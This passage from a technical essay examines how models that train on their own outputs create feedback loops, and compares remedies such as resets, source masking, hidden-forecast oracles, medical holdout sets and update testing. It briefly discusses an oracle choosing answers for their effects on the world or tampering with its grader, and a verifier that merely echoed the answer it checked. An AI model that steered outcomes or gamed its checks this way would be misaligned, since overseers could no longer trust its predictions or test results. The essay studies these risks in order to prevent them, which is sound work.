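A model's outputs can also reach the weights of later models, though more slowly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public internet content and information from users among the sources of training data for the company's models. An article written with ChatGPT could therefore become training data. So could a conversation in which ChatGPT summarised that article, if the user hadn't opted out. Both texts would first go through whatever filtering OpenAI does.

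Yu and colleagues describe growth in AI-written search results, but the strength of the loop for any one model also depends on what share of those pages it wrote. A page from an unrelated model is outside data, however poor it is. If a fifth of retrieved pages are AI-written and a quarter of those come from the model that retrieves them, 5% of what it retrieves is its own output.

In the earlier two-token example, at temperature 0.5, a model that trained half on its own text settled at 89% for a token that people use 80% of the time. If only 5% of its training text were its own, it would settle at about 81%. A real model might be more sensitive to this share, especially if its own pages were concentrated on a few topics that nobody else wrote about.

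### Looking for the loop in logs

Such a loop is hard to identify from a company's records of what the model produced and what data arrived afterwards, because data change for many reasons. Suppose the messages that users send to an assistant become steadily easier to predict over a month. The users may have picked up the assistant's phrasing, but a new group of users or a redesigned menu could produce the same log.

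In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a test for simple classification systems that separates changes in the data caused by the model's predictions ("performative drift") from changes with any other cause ("intrinsic drift"). The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an alternating checkerboard pattern.

For example, a lender could divide applicants into two income bands. For 1,000 applications, it would label everyone in the lower band a good risk and everyone in the upper band a bad one, regardless of the model's predictions. It would then swap the labels for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, the band being approved should grow each time. A rise in low-income applicants for some other reason would continue after the swap.

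The full method compares the first 100 and last 100 inputs in each of these trials. It measures how the share of each kind of input changed, separately for inputs the pattern labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

The researchers tried this on simulated streams of 100,000 inputs, with 50 runs at each setting. Each input source started with a random weight between 0 and 1, which determined how often it produced an input. When a prediction triggered feedback, the weight of that input's source changed by a fixed amount. The table shows how often the method detected an influence of each strength.

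| Change in weight per prediction | Self-defeating loop | Self-fulfilling loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method reliably found strong influence but couldn't distinguish the weakest influence from none. Across all the experiments, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without any influence, even though its significance threshold was 1%. A single positive result would therefore be weak evidence of influence.

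Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which looks for changes in the inputs, detected all but the weakest influence when paired with a model that caused drift. It did better than the checkerboard, but it can't identify what caused a change. DDM, which looks for rising error, never detected the loop. A self-fulfilling loop can lower a model's error, so this kind of detector may miss it.

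A feedback loop is even harder to detect once it has settled. If the model keeps handling some of the inputs during the test, it can push the data to a stable state, leaving no more drift to detect. Detection dropped noticeably when a model that did this handled just a quarter of the inputs, whereas a model that guessed at random, and so caused no drift, had to handle about three quarters before detection dropped.

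The researchers had no real dataset with known performative drift, so they added artificial feedback to three existing ones. Detection was nearly perfect on the water-quality and loan data, except at the weakest influence. It failed completely on the credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The method can also fail if other changes happen faster than the trials, or if a cluster of inputs drifts from one square of the pattern to another during a trial.

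Old logs aren't enough for this test, because the system must deliberately give some people wrong predictions while it runs. That may be acceptable for film recommendations but would be hard to defend for loans or medical advice.

A developer could apply a gentler version of the same idea to a language assistant by randomly giving some users a model that keeps its updates and others a frozen copy, then scoring both groups' later messages with one fixed model. If the average loss on those messages fell by 0.12 nats in the updating group and 0.09 in the frozen group, the updates would account for about 0.03 nats of the drop, apart from chance variation. The scoring model must be fixed because an updated model could get a lower loss simply by learning to predict its users better.

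This comparison measures only the effect of the updates, since the frozen assistant also influences its users. It understates that effect if influence spreads between the groups, for example when the updating model's answers end up on public web pages that both groups' assistants can retrieve.

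## Deployment conditions that open or close the loop

A developer can break a feedback loop without measuring it. Lasting damage requires four conditions: updates persist, the model influences its training data, the updated model produces the later outputs, and outside data arrive too rarely to correct the result. Removing any one of these should weaken the loop, but each remedy has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the learning that test-time training is meant to provide.

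### How long updates last

Resets limit how long any update can last. Luo and colleagues returned the smallest model's fast weights to their starting values at fixed intervals in their long text streams, while leaving recent text in the attention window. Without resets, the damage reached 3.01 nats. Resetting every 32 chunks reduced it to 1.92 nats, and resetting every eight chunks reduced it to 0.175 nats, about 6% of the damage without resets.

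Resets erase useful updates along with harmful ones. On streams of human-written text, ordinary updates lowered the loss by 0.085 nats. With a reset every eight chunks, they lowered it by 0.0375 nats, 44.1% as much.

Shrinking every update is a worse way to reduce the damage on self-written streams while keeping the benefit on human-written ones. The table shows how much of that damage and benefit remained under each method.

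| Method | Damage remaining | Benefit remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Updates at half size | 87% | 88% |
| Updates at a quarter | 78% | 74% |
| Updates at an eighth | 72% | 59% |
| Updates at a sixteenth | 32% | 45% |
| Full updates, reset every 8 chunks | 6% | 44% |

Updates at a sixteenth of normal size kept about as much of the benefit as resets did, but more than five times as much of the damage. This is probably because small updates still add up over a hundred chunks, while a reset stops the accumulation before it gets far. The comparison is rough because the resets and the smaller updates were tested in separate experiments.

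A fixed schedule can also reset a model that is working well, or reset a failing one too late. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, propose resetting only when a model seems close to collapse. They study image classifiers that train on their own unverified predictions and can end up assigning every image to a few classes. For each batch of images, their method averages the model's scores and measures how concentrated the resulting probabilities are. If the concentration rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to start. A larger rise resets more layers. With two other changes, these resets improved on the best earlier method by 44% on the hardest version of one benchmark.

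These classifiers couldn't affect which image came next, so it is unclear how well the method would work on text that a model writes itself. In text, the closest equivalent to predicting only a few classes is repetition, but Luo and colleagues found that repetition was a poor guide to which text did harm, so a text model would probably need a different warning sign.

How many users a failed run affects also depends on whether they share weights. In the text experiments, each stream had its own fast weights, so a failed run didn't harm the others. If the three closed-loop runs on household tasks had each served a different customer, two customers would have ended up with an agent that couldn't complete any unseen task, and the third would have had a working one. With shared weights, all three would have had the same agent, working or not.

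Sharing weights also has an advantage, because an update that combines many people's data is less affected by a mistake in any one conversation. But combining data doesn't correct a habit that the model shows everyone and that appears in everyone's data. A private adapter has only one person's data to correct it. Private weights therefore limit how many people a failure affects, but may not make failure less likely. This is an inference, since none of these experiments directly compared private and shared weights.

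### Leaving out text the model wrote

A system usually has a record of which words it generated, so it can keep the updates from text written by people and discard the rest. Luo and colleagues call this source masking. On a stream that mixed human-written and generated chunks, source masking gave a final loss of 3.81 nats, slightly lower than a more elaborate method that tested every update.

They then changed some or all of the labels marking each chunk as human-written or generated. With 39% of the labels wrong, source masking kept 26 updates from generated text and discarded 18 from human-written text, and the loss ended at 3.86 nats. With every label wrong, it kept exactly the updates it should have discarded, and the loss rose to 4.25 nats.

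Labels that record who wrote a text could easily be wrong in ordinary use. A user might paste yesterday's answer into today's message, or a search might return an article that the model wrote for somebody else. Such mistakes would mostly let the model's own text into the training data, whereas the errors in the experiment also kept other text out.

Even perfect source labels record only who wrote a text, not what influenced it. For example, a shop writes its own search results, but the agent's query determines which ones appear. If an agent trains only on its own actions, source masking leaves it nothing to learn from.

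### Training only on predictions that nobody read

When a model influences its training data through people who read its outputs, one remedy is to train it only on cases where nobody read its output. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. They worry that an oracle rewarded for accuracy might choose answers for their effects on the world.

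In one oracle design, the system occasionally and randomly hides an answer from everyone. It waits for the outcome, scores the answer automatically, and trains the oracle on that score. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward for it. The oracle therefore learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

In one test, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if its forecast was hidden, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if it was public. The network trained only on hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones.

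Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The network, trained on hidden forecasts, learns to forecast 6, and publishing this raises the actual profit to 7.8. A forecaster trained on public outcomes would instead settle at 10.5, the only forecast that matches the profit it produces (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). That forecast is accurate, but publishing it raises the profit by three quarters. Training on hidden forecasts keeps the forecaster's influence out of its training data, but makes the forecast wrong whenever people read it.

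Learning is also slow. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Hiding the answer also isn't enough if the operators then ask a second oracle the same question, because people may act on its answer, and the outcome would then reflect that forecast.

The idea carries over to ordinary machine learning. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes it as training on a random sample of cases, chosen after the model has made its prediction. The model can't tell which cases will be used for training, and its prediction must stay hidden until someone records the correct answer. Stuart_Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the approach works for a plain sequence predictor with no reward function.

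In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the grading system is part of the physical world, so an oracle might still affect it. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for such tampering, which is essentially the stop-gradient argument.

### A medical version, and who pays for it

Hospitals face the same problem with risk scores. Doctors can use a score called ASPRE to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to lower their risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. If developers later retrain the score on the same hospitals' records, women with warning signs will appear safer than they are, because many of them took aspirin after the score rated them high-risk.

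*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) suggests keeping a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients according to normal practice, and developers retrain the score only on this group's records. For a score refitted every five years, in a population with 400,000 pregnancies over that time, the paper estimates that the best group size is about 10,271 women, or 2.6%. The estimate relies on published figures and synthetic data because the researchers didn't have the original records.

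Doctors are less accurate in choosing whom to treat among women without a score, so more of these women develop pre-eclampsia. Enlarging this group makes the score more accurate for everyone else but leaves more women without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives expose the whole population to a growing error. Retraining on patients who received a score but no treatment doesn't solve the problem, because the score helped decide who went untreated.

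In this setting, the model has the advantage of predicting what would happen without its influence. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk of a blood clot without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A score that learns from treated patients could settle at 30%, because it would lead to mild treatment that leaves the real risk at 30%. The score would look accurate, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the 50% risk without treatment.

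The model's outputs can still influence the held-out group. Doctors who use a score every day may learn which patients it tends to flag and treat similar patients the same way, even without a score. Assigning each doctor to only one of the two groups reduces this influence, provided doctors' habits don't carry over when the groups change.

The approach suits systems with many users. If the score's error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the held-out group, the best group size rises only with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients require a group twice as large. A private adapter has one user. It could hold out some occasions, but its outputs on other days would still affect that user.

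### Letting a different model produce the outputs

The loop also breaks if the model that learns isn't the one that writes or acts. In the earlier text experiments, using a frozen copy of the model as the writer removed almost all the damage. But then users get answers from that copy, which never improves.

This arrangement makes the most sense when the learner has a separate job, such as flagging unusual messages in a frozen assistant's conversation. Otherwise, a developer could periodically test the learner and then let it replace the frozen copy. Each replacement would let what the model has learned affect later data, so the loop would return, but much more slowly, and the developer could stop it each time. The robot system VANE uses a short delay of this kind. Context swapping also separates a learner from the data it influenced, but it suits personal assistants poorly.

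### How often outside text arrives

Outside text can correct a model that trains on its own writing, but the timing matters as much as the amount. Luo and colleagues replaced some of the 105 self-written chunks with human-written ones and kept all the updates. The table lists the results by the longest unbroken run of self-written chunks.

| Longest self-written stretch | Human-written chunks | Spacing | Damage (nats) | Share of damage remaining |
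|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0 | None | 1.19 | 100% |
| 17 | 5 | Even | 1.03 | 87% |
| 12 | 33 | Bursts | 0.72 | 60% |
| 8 | 11 | Even | 0.44 | 37% |
| 4 | 21 | Even | 0.08 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | Even | 0.07 | 6% |

Across all rows, the damage decreases as the longest stretch gets shorter. Human-written chunks made up 31% of the 105 chunks in both 33-chunk schedules, but the damage was ten times as large when they came in bursts. Eleven evenly spaced human-written chunks resulted in less damage than 33 in bursts. The model learned about equally well from the 33 human-written chunks under either schedule (a benefit of about 0.10 nats), so a developer who measured only that benefit would miss the difference in damage.

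Outside text can help even if the model only reads it and doesn't train on it. In another experiment, the model read a human-written chunk this way at every eighth position, and its final loss was 4.83 nats, compared with 6.40 when it skipped those positions. Reading good text probably improves what the model writes next, and therefore its next training data. The remedy is only partial, since about half of the damage remained in a separate comparison.

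In practice, a user's reply to the model's last answer may not count as outside text, even if the user typed every word.

### Testing each update before keeping it

All of these remedies treat good and bad updates alike, or sort them by where the text came from. Luo and colleagues also tried testing the updates themselves, using a method called Settlement:

1. The model trains on a chunk, but the system stores the resulting weight change, δ, instead of applying it.
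2. The system waits for human-written text that played no part in producing δ. If none arrives, it uses text saved from the human-written opening.
3. It measures the loss on this text twice, once with the current weights W and once with W + δ, keeping the attention window the same.
4. If the loss with W + δ is no higher, the system keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it.
5. It tests the next stored change against the weights it now has, including any changes it has just accepted.

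On self-written streams, Settlement rejected nearly all updates from generated text, keeping 22 of 936 in the 125-million-parameter model and 18 of 312 in the 760-million-parameter model. Compared with discarding all such updates, the final loss was 0.07 nats higher in the smaller model and 0.02 lower in the larger, and both intervals include zero. Keeping every update would have added 3.18 and 1.26 nats, so Settlement avoided this damage, although the models learned almost nothing useful from their own text.

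The main advantage is that the model can keep learning from other text. On entirely human-written streams, Settlement kept 89 of 113 updates and improved the loss by 0.053 nats, slightly more than the 0.045 from keeping all of them.

Testing, or settlement, also worked better than combining two of the milder remedies. In a small comparison on four books, settlement alone left 0.04 nats of damage, compared with 0.28 nats when the model made quarter-sized updates and also read human-written text.

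### Why separately approved updates can fail together

The fifth step is essential. One version of the method tested every update against the same starting weights and then applied all the approved ones at once. On human-written text, it approved all 113 updates. None worsened the predictions on its own, but together they left the model's loss 1.09 nats higher than if it had never updated.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and its loss is (w − 1)². Ten proposed updates would each add 0.3 to w. Each one alone lowers the loss from 1 to 0.49, so all ten pass if the system tests them separately. Applying them all moves w to 3 and raises the loss to 4. If the system instead tests each update after applying the ones it has already accepted, it accepts the first three, which bring w to 0.9 and the loss to 0.01, and rejects the fourth because it would overshoot 1 and raise the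 loss.

The same problem could arise if several copies of an assistant adapt in parallel and a developer merges their approved changes. The developer would need to test the merged model as well as each change.

Testing can take a lot of work when it requires completing tasks. On the household tasks, the current and proposed agents each attempted 20 validation tasks at every check. A run had 12 checks, so testing took 480 attempts, more than the 274 tasks the agent was meant to do.

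### Checking majority votes with a tool

Models that train on their own majority votes need a different kind of check, because a wrong answer can win the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* introduces T³RL, which tests answers before the vote. A second language model, the verifier, reads each response and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the results match, the response gets extra votes, typically five instead of one. Two verified copies of the right answer would therefore beat nine unverified copies of a wrong one. Training still rewards every response that gives the winning answer.

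T³RL beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where a small mathematics model's score rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Checking 64 responses per question used 61% more tokens than plain voting, but with only 16 responses the model still scored 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than plain voting.

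The gain was much larger on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. Plain majority voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver as the tool raised it to 78.5%.

In one test, the verifier judged responses correctly only 73% of the time, which helps explain why giving verified answers extra votes worked better than ignoring unverified ones. A verifier with only half a billion parameters lowered average accuracy across the three tests to 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. Although instructed to recompute each answer independently, it often wrote a program that simply printed the answer it was supposed to check.

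### When the model has influenced the check

The small verifier shows how a check can fail when the model being checked influences it. The Python interpreter worked correctly, but the program it ran contained the model's own answer, so the check confirmed whatever the model had written.

A similar problem could affect Settlement. Suppose people used the first of two tokens 80% of the time before a model's release, and 90% after months of reading its answers. A proposed update raises the model's probability for that token from 80% to 90%. The update lowers the loss on recent text by about 0.04 nats, so it passes. It would fail on text from before the release, where it raises the loss by about the same amount. The recent text accurately reflects how people now write, but it can't show that the model caused the change. If the updated model then moves people's habits further, the next update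 will pass as well.

Holding each update back until after its own test doesn't remove the influence of updates that the system accepted earlier.

The experiment with wrong labels shows that Settlement can tolerate some machine-written test text, but it doesn't cover text that changes along with the model. Settlement used the same labels to find its test text, so when every label was wrong, the text it treated as human-written was really generated. Across three runs, it still kept all 120 updates from human-written text and rejected all 219 from generated text. However, the researchers had fixed the stream in advance, so nothing the model learned could change the test text.

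The safest test text is older than the deployment or comes from people who never see the model's output. Old text becomes less relevant as the world changes, and keeping a group of people away from the model has the same drawbacks as it does in a hospital. Calculations and logic puzzles avoid both problems because the model can't influence the correct answers, but few writing tasks have answers that a program can verify.

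### Four deployments compared

The table applies the four conditions to four possible products. Its entries are inferences, because none of the studies tested these exact deployments.

| Deployment | Do updates persist? | Do the training data carry the model's influence? | Does the updated model produce later outputs? | Do outside data arrive often? | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser, reset after each file | Only within a file | Very little | Yes, for one summary | Yes | Low |
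| Long-form writing assistant | For the whole draft | Yes, mostly its own text | Yes | Only if the user writes often | High in long unattended runs |
| Web agent with lasting weights | Across tasks | Yes, through its actions | Yes | Rarely, unless the developer adds them | High |
| Published forecaster that trains on outcomes | Indefinitely | As far as readers act on forecasts | Yes | Depends on the subject | Depends on the readers |

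The summariser is the safest deployment. If it works like TTT-E2E, a 50,000-token report gives it about fifty updates on outside text. An 800-token summary doesn't fill a chunk, so the model never trains on it. Even a summary ten times as long would fill only eight chunks, the same amount of self-written text that Tandon and colleagues found harmless. The model's outputs can still enter its training data if people paste old summaries into new reports, but each reset limits what the model learns from them.

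The writing assistant is closest to the experiments on long text streams, so they are fairly direct evidence that it could fail. The risk depends on how people use it. If an author adds a page of new material after every three or four pages from the model, the text would resemble the evenly spaced schedules, which left 6% to 7% of the damage. If the author approves whole chapters of 12,000 tokens, the text would be closer to the bursts, which left 60%. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used unrelated passages from books, while an author's additions would respond to the model's draft.

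Source masking looks like the best first remedy here, because the editing software can record which words the model produced. Pasted and heavily edited passages would still cause labelling errors. The author's earlier books could be used to test updates, as long as the model didn't help write them.

For the web agent, the direct evidence comes from the shopping and household simulations. Source masking would help only partly, because the agent also chooses which pages it sees. Testing each batch of updates on tasks with known results would be a better safeguard. On the real web, unlike in the simulations, no reset removes the agent's earlier reviews and edits, so it may also come across them months later.

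The traffic forecaster case relies on theory and toy examples. Source masking doesn't work here, because nobody can tell which part of a traffic count the forecast caused. Withholding the forecast on random days would provide cleaner data, although drivers might still remember the previous day's forecast. But a model trained only on those days would predict traffic as if nobody had read the forecast, which isn't what a driver choosing a route needs to know.

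For traffic, it may be better to train on the ordinary counts and take small steps. Traffic forecasts are partly self-defeating, and in the simple forecasting example, small enough steps converged for self-defeating forecasts. A bank's forecast of its own customers' withdrawals is more dangerous because it can be self-fulfilling. Training on the outcomes could then strengthen a panic, so the bank would have more reason to withhold some forecasts or publish none.
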